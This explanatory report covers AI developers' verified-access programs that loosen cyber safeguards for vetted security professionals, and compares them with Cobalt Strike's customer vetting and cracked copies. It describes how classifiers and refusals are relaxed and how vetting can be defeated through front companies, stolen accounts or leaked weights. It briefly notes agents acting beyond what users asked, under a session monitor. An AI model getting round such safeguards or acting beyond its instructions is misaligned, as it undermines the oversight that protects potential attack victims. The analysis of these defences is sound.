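# Verified-access programs that relax AI safeguards for security professionals

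## What verified access to AI models for security work is

In a verified-access program, an AI developer checks who a person or organization is and what work they do before giving them a model with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run such a program. Depending on the program, eligible users include corporate security teams, firms hired to test clients' networks by breaking into them, government agencies and maintainers of open-source software.

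Developers created these programs because general-purpose models quickly became good at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might be able to write working attacks on well-defended systems. Developers restricted their public models to keep criminals from using them for hacking, but the restrictions also blocked a lot of legitimate security work. Verified access lets people who can show that they do this work use the models for some of it.

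### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse, and an exploit is code that abuses it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows the difference with a case in which OpenAI used one of its security models to study V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly treat the position as inside the list and skip its usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory used for something else.

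That skipped check is the vulnerability, and it does no harm by itself. An exploit would be JavaScript that triggers the error on purpose and uses the stray memory access to run the attacker's instructions. V8 isolates its memory to contain such errors, so a full attack needed a second flaw to escape that isolation, and the model found one. Security professionals call two or more flaws used in sequence an exploit chain. Both flaws were zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. OpenAI's researchers reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix under the catalogue number CVE-2026-15903. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after allowing time for a fix.

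Much security work consists of attacking systems with permission. In a penetration test, the owner of a system has testers attack it to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. Red teaming is similar, but the testers usually play a particular adversary and try to reach a goal without the defenders noticing. The owner's permission covers only certain systems and actions, which make up the authorized scope. A command that is part of a tester's job within that scope may be a crime if the tester runs it on a server outside it.

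Defenders and attackers may both ask a model to prove that a flaw can be exploited. Automated scans produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them harmless in practice, and a working exploit shows a defender which ones need fixing urgently. Some security experts complain that many AI-found flaws in particular are neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A defender may also want to rerun the exploit after the repair to check that it now fails. An attacker wants the code in order to use it. Their requests can be worded identically, and the same answer is useful to both. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which nothing in the request can establish.

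Even a milder request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", could be preparation for either a patch or a break-in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this example. The model has no sure way to check that the code belongs to the person asking. Verified access covers this kind of dual-use cyber work, meaning tasks that help both defenders and attackers.

Verified access concerns security work that is neither open to everyone nor banned outright. The first October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's scheme, lists work that anyone may do on the public models: reviewing code for security, patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, and sorting security alerts. Malware analysis and exploit validation may trigger the safeguards. Anthropic prohibits even approved users from acts such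 as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### Two places where a request can stop

A request for dual-use work can fail in two ways, and the user may not be able to tell which has happened. The model itself may refuse because of how the developer trained it, or a separate program called a classifier may block the request or the answer, regardless of what the model would have done. The classifier sorts text into categories, in this case roughly "ordinary" and "suspicious".

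OpenAI described the two layers separately as early as December 2025. It trains its models to refuse clearly abusive requests and runs detection systems across its products. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or pass the case on for enforcement. A defender whose prompt is rerouted could get a poor answer where they might have expected an error message.

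Removing a classifier is different from changing what the model itself refuses. A developer can turn off a classifier for one customer and keep it on for everyone else. Refusals come from the model's training, so changing them reliably tends to take more training or a different model. OpenAI's verified-access program, Daybreak, is an example. In August 2026, its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the system-level screening from a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused some requests, such as penetration tests of live production systems.

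OpenAI published several models' responses to one such request, for a Mac program that would bypass the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without the screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, answered. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests like this, removing the screening raised the share completed only from 1.5% to 2.0%, but the test was built from the hardest cases and is a poor guide to everyday defensive work.

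The companies' wording can blur the difference between a model's refusals and blocks by separate classifiers. OpenAI's current help page for Daybreak says Blue gives "reduced refusals", but the August announcement described the removal of screening, so "refusal" on the help page seems to cover both layers. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* distinguishes the two, stating that approved members may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work while the company tries to reduce false alarms.

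Safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes OpenAI's filters in nearly the same terms. "Cyber work" probably means specialist security work here, because the claim would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the list of tasks open to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

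### The parts of a program

A verified-access program checks the user, relaxes the model's safeguards for them, and sets conditions that apply for as long as they have access.

The check establishes identity and occupation. Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, asks an organization for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks both to describe their security work. Google examines an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. These checks don't reveal what a person intends with a particular request. The developer has replaced its judgment of each request, which it could not make well, with a judgment of the user. In April 2026, Axios described OpenAI's approach as a shift away from limiting what models can do and toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

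Verified access relaxes safeguards less than phrases like "unrestricted model" suggest. Anthropic's program loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same limits on biology as anyone else. At OpenAI, approval has no effect until someone turns on Daybreak for a user or project, and the setting is off by default in the company's Codex app.

Google's program fits the definition less clearly. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Fairwind as a limited-access program built around Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google's most advanced security model. Google DeepMind adds that partners may carry out dual-use tasks such as authorized threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Neither account mentions a specific safeguard that Google relaxes. Partners do get priority access to a specialized model. The model may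 also decline fewer requests than Google's public models, but this is only a reasonable guess.

Access comes with conditions. Members may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not share their access with outsiders, though Anthropic and OpenAI have separate routes for firms that serve customers. Anthropic stores members' data by default so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Google requires partner organizations to track which employees use the model. These conditions make up for the limits of vetting, since vetted employees can later misuse their access and thieves can steal vetted accounts.

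### Neighbouring arrangements

Models ordinarily get a general release, which lets anyone with an account use them under the standard safeguards. Verified access is usually offered in addition to general release, and some of the models involved are the same ones the public uses.

Free credits reduce what a team pays to use a model but don't change the model's safeguards. They are easy to confuse with verified access, partly because developers announce the two together. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, Anthropic (2026) also began to offer open-source projects regular free security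 scans by its strongest models, which maintainers can receive without having access to a less restricted model themselves.

Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also get special access to models, often before release, to measure what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. An agency that wants to protect its own network may instead join a verified-access program as a member. Fairwind admits national cyber authorities, and Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams. OpenAI did not offer its April 2026 security model to US agencies at launch, although it was in talks with them.

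A bug bounty is a payment offered to outsiders who report flaws. AI developers run bounties on their own safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. Under verified access, the developer instead relaxes the safeguards so that users can test other software. People who earn bounties from software companies can apply to Anthropic's verified-access program as individuals.

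### The main programs and their dates

OpenAI's Daybreak, which now includes Trusted Access for Cyber, has a Blue tier for defensive work on general-purpose models and a Red tier for authorized attack work with specialized ones. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers three tiers of loosened safeguards on its Claude models, including the Mythos line, which is its most capable at hacking. Google's Fairwind gives governments, critical infrastructure operators and large technology platforms a security model and CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Fairwind had more than 650 partners at launch, according to Flynn.

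OpenAI and Anthropic differed on how widely to share their models for security work. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release and gave it to about 40 organizations under the name Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) named those three companies among the partners, and Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) added CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Nvidia. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, initially to a limited group, and said it would extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

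The gap has since narrowed. For six months, Anthropic ran two schemes side by side. Glasswing supplied the stronger model, while the original Cyber Verification Program, which was free, loosened the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the company merged the two schemes in October, and individual researchers can now apply for a tier that includes Mythos.

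OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest security model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, a feature that Riley (2026) also put in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. Even so, OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned about what the model could do in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

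| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Opens its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which supports defensive projects and changes no safeguards |
| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI | Says that a trusted access program for cyberdefense is coming |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic | Launches Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview |
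| April 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Launches Daybreak, by the account of SiliconANGLE |
| August 10, 2026 | OpenAI | Adds the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| September 2, 2026 | Google | Launches the Fairwind Program with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| October 6, 2026 | Anthropic | Merges Glasswing and the original Cyber Verification Program into three tiers |
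| November 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces GPT-6 Cyber, which needs an approval of its own within Daybreak Red |

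## Customer vetting for Cobalt Strike and the spread of cracked copies

Sellers of hacking tools were vetting their customers years before AI developers began to. One well-documented example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit for imitating an intruder who is already inside a client's network. A tester places a small program called Beacon on one of the client's computers and directs it from a control server to test whether the client's security staff can spot the intrusion and respond. Raphael Mudge's company Strategic Cyber released the kit in 2012. Its current owner, the American software company Fortra, says Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", a resemblance that makes it about as useful to a criminal as to a tester.

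### How the seller screens buyers

Fortra checks every order and trial request for signs of deception and assesses its risk, considering the buyer's location and whether they have a plausible use for Cobalt Strike. Only approved applicants can download it. They must agree to use it ethically, and some must also accept a more detailed statement of permitted uses.

Export rules also create a legal duty to vet customers. The US Department of Commerce has classified Cobalt Strike under number 5D002.c.1, part of a category for information-security software. The classification determines which countries and kinds of users Fortra may supply. Fortra checks foreign applicants against US lists of prohibited parties, which include people under sanctions for hacking, and reports all foreign sales and trials to the US government. Core Security's *Thank You For Your Interest in Cobalt Strike!*, a page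 for people who ask for a price, states that the government requires the vetting.

Strategic Cyber described refusing a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a government email address. The company had no doubts about the department's identity or location, but it could not see why a small police force would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later, it received a follow-up in garbled English under the sender name "Minolta Copier". Staff looked up the first part of the address and found that it was a model of office copier. They concluded that someone had hacked the department, and they phoned the department to warn it. The account was real, so the request would have passed if the company had checked only identity and not whether the department had a plausible use for the software.

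Sellers have also refused some legitimate defenders. Earlier owners of Cobalt Strike restricted sales to cybersecurity vendors, according to a comment quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024). MDSec, which sells a rival kit called Nighthawk, requires customers to buy at least three licenses, which excludes individuals, contractors and very small teams. MDSec says this makes vetting much easier because mostly established teams will pay the price, though critics have attacked the rule on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic admit individuals, which is fairer to independent researchers but probably leaves the companies with more applicants to check and less evidence about each.

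Fortra also builds two safeguards into the product. The trial version is worse at evading defenses than the paid one, and the paid version marks the files it generates with a customer identifier so investigators can trace them to a license.

### How copies escaped

The seller had little control over a copy after delivering it. Cobalt Strike runs on the customer's own machines, so anyone who obtained the files could alter them. Criminals cracked the downloadable trial by disabling its license controls, and unauthorized copies began to appear on dark-web markets, according to the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. A cracked copy of version 4.0 was circulating by March 2020, three months after the seller released that version.

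At the end of October 2020, someone posted what looked like Cobalt Strike's source code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that users copied it 172 times in 12 days. There was some dispute over whether the code was genuine. The news site Bleeping Computer thought someone had reconstructed it from the finished program and removed the license check.

Richer criminals could get a genuine license. The ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 on one, about half for the license itself and the rest for a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang (Krebs on Security, 2022). Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, cites the purchase as a sign that vetting had driven up the black-market price. It probably had, but Conti, which also budgeted thousands of dollars a month for job-site subscriptions, could afford the extra cost.

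The customer identifier failed too. Hu studied data collected from more than 24,000 control servers between 2018 and 2022 and found that pirates usually overwrote the identifier with a fixed number, so it could not be used to identify the customer whose copy had leaked. The false numbers did help defenders, because a file carrying a familiar one was most likely criminal.

### The growth of criminal use

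The security company Proofpoint, which mainly sees attacks that arrive by email, measured a 161% rise in malicious use of Cobalt Strike from 2019 to 2020. Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) also shows a change in who used the kit. From 2016 to 2018, Proofpoint attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it found to large criminal organizations or state-linked hacking groups. From 2019 to mid-2021, it could link only 15% to any known group. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, but together they suggest that the kit had spread from a few well-funded groups to many lesser ones.

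The SANS Institute, a security training organization, attributes much of this spread to the GitHub leak. But the leak happened near the end of 2020, so it can explain at most part of the increase Proofpoint reported for the whole year. The cracked copy from March is a more likely cause.

Piracy also removed much of the need for skill. The legal product comes with free training guides and videos, and the National Crime Agency, the British police body for organized crime, found that criminals who adopted the kit needed little expertise or money. Well-equipped attackers kept using it too, including Russia's foreign intelligence service, which used Beacon in the espionage campaign uncovered in December 2020 that worked through SolarWinds software.

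Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Some of these attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. The figure counts attacks by those families, so some may not have involved a cracked copy. Microsoft also observed groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

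### The crackdown

Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, released signatures for detecting Cobalt Strike in 2020, according to Tech Newsday's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors' use of Cobalt Strike*. In November 2022 Google published 165 detection rules, which are patterns that security software can use to recognize a file. Its researchers had found 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, Security Affairs reported, and had collected program files from releases as far back as 2012. A Google engineer said the aim was to "move the tool back to the domain of legitimate red teams", according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*. Cracked copies were typically one release behind the commercial product, as Tech Newsday explains, so Google wrote rules for every version except the current one. Testers who kept their software up to date could therefore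 keep using it without triggering the new rules.

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organizations share security information, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who then helped take the servers offline. Microsoft and Fortra also brought copyright claims over the altered code. Fortra changed the software to block the methods pirates had used on older versions.

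Police from seven countries followed with Operation Morpheus in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency led the operation and Europol coordinated it. Police and their private partners flagged 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. The operation had taken more than two and a half years to prepare.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80%. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the drop to Fortra's two years of work with Microsoft and Health-ISAC.

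### What independent counts show

Independent trackers agree that Cobalt Strike has declined, but disagree on when and by how much. They count control servers, some of which belong to legitimate testers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Fortra's. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024), which covers the servers that criminals use to direct infected machines, reported a 41% fall in misuse of the kit in the first half of 2024. Nearly all of that period came before Morpheus. A year later, Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) still called the kit "ever-present".

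Two other companies published figures for all of 2025. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections. Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running attack-simulation tools fell further, but partly because Recorded Future had begun tracking more competing tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports a fall of 34% or more, based on a count of 3,944 servers, but elsewhere it counts over 6,000 for the year, which would mean almost no fall.

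The sharpest drop came in 2026. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that Sliver, a free, open-source kit with similar uses, had taken first place.

| Tracker and period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, 2025 | Over half of attack-simulation servers, down from about two-thirds in 2024 | Lost fifth place to another kit, RedGuard |
| Bridewell, 2025 | 38.4% of such servers, down from 42% | 23.2%, up from about 15% |
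| Spamhaus, January to June 2026 | 1,110 servers, down from 3,451 in the previous half-year | 3,008 servers, up from 1,904 |

Spamhaus leaves open whether the 68% drop came from successful disruption, a change of tactics or both. Switching to Sliver can account for only part of it, since by Spamhaus's count Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104. Cobalt Strike, Sliver and a third kit called Havoc together fell by about 24%, less than the 30% fall across all the control servers Spamhaus tracks.

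Changes at a few hosting companies may explain some of the rest. In Bridewell's data for 2025, the Chinese cloud providers Alibaba and Tencent hosted 31% of Cobalt Strike servers. In the first half of 2026, Spamhaus found 61% fewer new control servers of every kind at Alibaba and 66% fewer at Tencent. Criminals may have moved or hidden those servers without giving up the software. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) still lists Cobalt Strike among the ten malware families that users most often submitted for analysis in that half-year.

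Attackers who leave Cobalt Strike have plenty of alternatives. Most of the 20 leading kits in Recorded Future's ranking are at least partly open source, so nobody vets the people who download them. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, leaked and spread among criminals much as Cobalt Strike had. Several ransomware gangs have used AdaptixC2, a newer kit. From October to December 2025, Bridewell found more servers running AdaptixC2 than running either Havoc or Brute Ratel. Even if Fortra had vetted its customers perfectly, criminals would have had other tools, though perhaps less convenient ones.

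### Delivered software and hosted models

Unlike Cobalt Strike customers, users in the main AI programs never receive the product. OpenAI, for example, keeps its security models on servers it controls and sends back only the answers, so a user has no license check to remove and no software to pass on. The developer can log requests and close an account, whereas Fortra needed a court order and the help of internet providers to act against cracked copies of its software. A user also cannot overwrite the customer identifier, because the developer keeps the record of which account sent each request. Cobalt Strike's history therefore gives little reason to expect pirated copies of a hosted model, unless someone steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run it.

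The ways around vetting apply much better to AI access. A front company like the one Conti paid could apply and describe real security work. If the gang's requests resembled that work, the developer might not detect the deception from its logs. A thief could also take over an account that has already passed the checks, as the hacker at the police department tried to do using someone else's identity.

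Criminals already steal access to ordinary AI services, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. In its proposed *Amended Complaint*, Microsoft accuses a group of misusing its hosted OpenAI service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an LLMjacking campaign in which the attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that speed, an intruder could do a lot before anyone closed the account. Closing an account also doesn't remove the answers a user has already saved. If a model has written a working exploit, the exploit can circulate just as the cracked kits did.

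Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are more like the cracked copies. Nobody can recall them or switch them off, and users can retrain them to refuse less. But as with Sliver, nobody has to steal or crack anything to get one. Cobalt Strike's recent decline suggests that attackers will turn to such alternatives when they are good enough. It doesn't show whether open-weight models are good enough, which depends on how far they trail the restricted ones at hacking.

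A restricted model whose weights had leaked would be the nearest equivalent to a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future lists the leaked source code among the reasons for Cobalt Strike's prevalence in 2025, five years after the code appeared on GitHub. A leaked model would be just as hard to withdraw, though it would probably lose its value sooner as newer models surpassed it.

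## How developers loosen cyber safeguards for approved users

Fortra could offer customers only two fixed versions of Cobalt Strike: a weaker trial and the full product. OpenAI and Anthropic can vary what approved customers get in more ways. They can separately adjust the classifiers that screen a customer's requests, the training of the model that answers them, and which people in the customer's organization get the looser settings. They can also withhold access to the model and share only its results.

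These adjustments differ greatly in how much they allow. In OpenAI's August 2026 figures, switching off the classifiers barely changed the share of the most sensitive requests that were answered, while a retrained model answered nearly all of them.

### Switching off or retuning the classifiers

Classifiers are the easiest safeguard to change. A developer can apply full screening to most accounts, looser screening to some and none to others. If it withdraws a customer's approval, it can restore the screening without retraining anything.

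Daybreak Blue takes the simplest approach and removes the screening altogether. Anthropic instead adjusts its safeguards to the customer's access tier. Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers, permits malware analysis and vulnerability validation, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. The safeguards at the lowest tier therefore have to distinguish between kinds of dual-use work, which is hard to do well because validating a vulnerability often involves writing some exploit code.

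Classifiers also let a developer offer much the same model to two groups of users. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as a first step toward widening access to its Mythos-class models, since Fable was broadly available but blocked dual-use cyber work. By that description, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards.

After a developer switches off a classifier, the model can still refuse requests and the developer can still monitor the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, lists refusals, system-level monitors and offline detection, which looks for misuse outside the live conversation, as safeguards. OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak accounts after it removes the blocks.

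With Astra, OpenAI also added a monitor to every session in which the model uses tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, and can intervene in severe cases. Vetting users doesn't remove the need for this monitor, because an honest user's agent can still do something the user never asked for.

### Training a model to refuse less

OpenAI built a test called Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to measure how often its models answer advanced security requests. The requests involve exploit chains, ways around login checks, and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than an account should have).

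| Configuration | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing; this is the public model with its usual screening | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Removed the screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Supplied an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Retrained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less and to do better at security tasks | 95.0% |

Removing the screening barely changed the result because Sol already declined almost everything, leaving 98 of every 100 requests uncompleted even without the classifiers. The classifiers may have flagged a large share of the test, but nearly all of those requests would have failed anyway. They changed the outcome only for the roughly one request in 200 that Sol would otherwise have completed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests in the test, so the half-point gap could come from a handful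 of prompts or from chance.

The most useful comparison is between Sol with Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI built one from the other. The 93-percentage-point gap must come almost entirely from the extra training. GPT-5.5-Cyber belongs to an older generation, so its score reflects both a different starting model and different training. Some security researchers whom OpenAI had approved to use it still complained of persistent refusals. Like Sol, it declined the request for a Mac program to decrypt Chrome's cookies.

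OpenAI describes the test as counting how often a model will respond, so it measures willingness rather than skill, and an exploit that fails to run could presumably still count as a completed request. OpenAI wrote the test to show how much less its new model refuses, and outsiders can't rerun it because OpenAI keeps it internal. Axios reported the same percentages, but as OpenAI's results rather than a separate measurement.

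A high score is also good only if the person asking has permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber would probably help a thief who used an approved tester's account just as readily.

Daybreak Blue may still be useful despite these figures. In malware analysis or incident response, Sol may refuse much less often, and the classifiers could then cause most of the failures. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, which makes sense if they do this kind of work, but it published no completion rate for everyday tasks.

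OpenAI's system card for Astra reports how often the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to trick Astra into giving unsafe help with cyberattacks, violence or biological threats. The company switched off its production classifiers for the test, so the results reflect the model's training alone. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognize familiar tricks. Astra refused at high rates. These scores shouldn't be compared with the 95.0%, which comes from a test that scores a model on helping people OpenAI has already vetted.

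OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that the model declines a wider range of dual-use work for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI describes this control only as a way to tighten refusals. If the same method could also loosen them, a developer could relax a general model's refusals for approved users without training a separate model. But a person who learned to trigger the looser setting could then get around the vetting.

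The most permissive form of this approach is what OpenAI calls a helpful-only model, which is trained without the usual refusals. OpenAI used one to measure what Astra could do in biology, because the ordinary version would have declined some of the questions. GPT-5.6-Cyber falls between an ordinary model and a helpful-only one. It still left 5% of the requests on the advanced test uncompleted, and customers cannot fine-tune it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

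### Adding specialized security training

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and building exploit chains. A developer could make a model refuse less without improving its hacking skills, or improve those skills without changing how often it refuses.

The specialized training had mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on a harder test under the standard turn limit. Sol also did better on an exercise in finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. A team whose requests Sol already answers might therefore gain little from the specialized model.

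The customer accounts OpenAI chose to quote in its announcement also don't cleanly separate greater skill from fewer refusals. In one, Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He credited better reasoning about exploits and said fewer unnecessary refusals also helped researchers keep their momentum. Some of the earlier failures may have been refusals, in which case the new model's advantage in skill is smaller than it looks.

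Separate security models bring extra upkeep. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and, two months later, GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley describes as an Astra model. OpenAI will retire the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on February 1, 2027, so anyone still using it will have to switch models by then.

They may also be more dangerous if they leak. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol would escape OpenAI's classifiers but would still have a model trained to refuse, while a stolen copy of GPT-5.6-Cyber would comply with most of the thief's requests. A thief with enough skill and computing power could probably train the refusals out of Sol, so this difference might not last.

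### Limiting permission to a workspace, role or project

A developer can loosen safeguards for only some of an approved company's uses of a model. Suppose a bank uses Claude both for its security team and for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. If the looser safeguards applied to the whole account, a customer might be able to get the chatbot to help with an attack.

The bank can avoid this because Anthropic attaches the permission to a workspace, a separate area within the bank's developer account. An administrator puts the security team in one workspace with the permission and leaves the chatbot in another without it. Anthropic doesn't allow the permission on an account's default workspace. It gives no reason, but unrelated projects could easily end up there.

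On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the administrator attaches the permission to a role the company has defined, and only people in that role get it. A company with more than one tier can keep each in its own workspace or role. Anthropic recommends giving the highest tier only to the small group whose work still fails at the tier below, and no permission at all to employees who don't do security work. Its cheaper Team plan can't divide access this way, so approval loosens the safeguards for every user in the organization.

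An organization can also lose access by accident because of these settings. The two higher tiers have seat limits, and every administrator uses a seat, even those who do no security work. If the organization exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it removes enough people. A workspace also stays inactive until its login keys meet the tier's security rules.

Software that calls GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, must name the user's permission in the request by including the access value "daybreak_red", according to the model's entry in the software directory TrustList. A program written for ordinary use therefore won't reach the model by mistake.

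These settings reduce the number of people and programs that have the looser safeguards, so there are also fewer accounts worth stealing. They don't change what the model can do or how it was trained.

### Giving users the results without the model

A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model toward something harmful. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that.

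Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, works this way. Since August 21, 2026, Enterprise plan customers have been able to run its scans on Claude Mythos 5. The user picks a code repository for Mythos to examine in the background, but has no place to ask Mythos for an exploit. For each flaw, the user gets a category from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix.

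If the user then wants help applying the fix, they can use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with whatever models the customer already has. A person has to approve each patch before it is applied. The scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos anywhere else or change the safeguards on their other models. If their ordinary Claude model blocks exploit work, it will still do so after a Mythos scan has found the flaw.

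Security companies can build similar products for their customers. Anthropic is working with partners to build tools that use Mythos 5 for jobs such as handling alerts and repairing flaws, with checks that the model stays on the intended task. Axios reported that OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks use its models in security products and services.

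Anthropic sorts these offerings by how much access the customer has to the model. In a managed service, the security company's own staff use Claude and review the results before the customer sees them. In a constrained product, the customer runs a tool but can't direct the model or read its raw output. Every other customer-facing product is unconstrained, including one with a chat box. When Anthropic merged its programs in October, it accepted applications only for managed services. It now also accepts constrained products for defensive work if data retention is on, but it still doesn't accept unconstrained products.

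Restricting the output reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a list of serious flaws is still useful to an attacker, especially if thousands of other organizations run the same open-source code. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, but having a repository is weak evidence of owning it, since anyone can copy open-source code and thieves can steal private code.

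Even a patch can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra, a model receives the vulnerable code, the patch, a short description of the flaw and other materials, and must write an exploit. Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of the older flaws from its training data. Withholding direct access to Mythos still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs a second model that can turn the patch into an exploit and won't refuse to do so.

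A scanner that only returns a finished report is a poor substitute for the model when defenders need to ask questions as they work. A tester, for example, may want to know why an exploit failed or whether two minor flaws combine into a serious one.

### What stays blocked after approval

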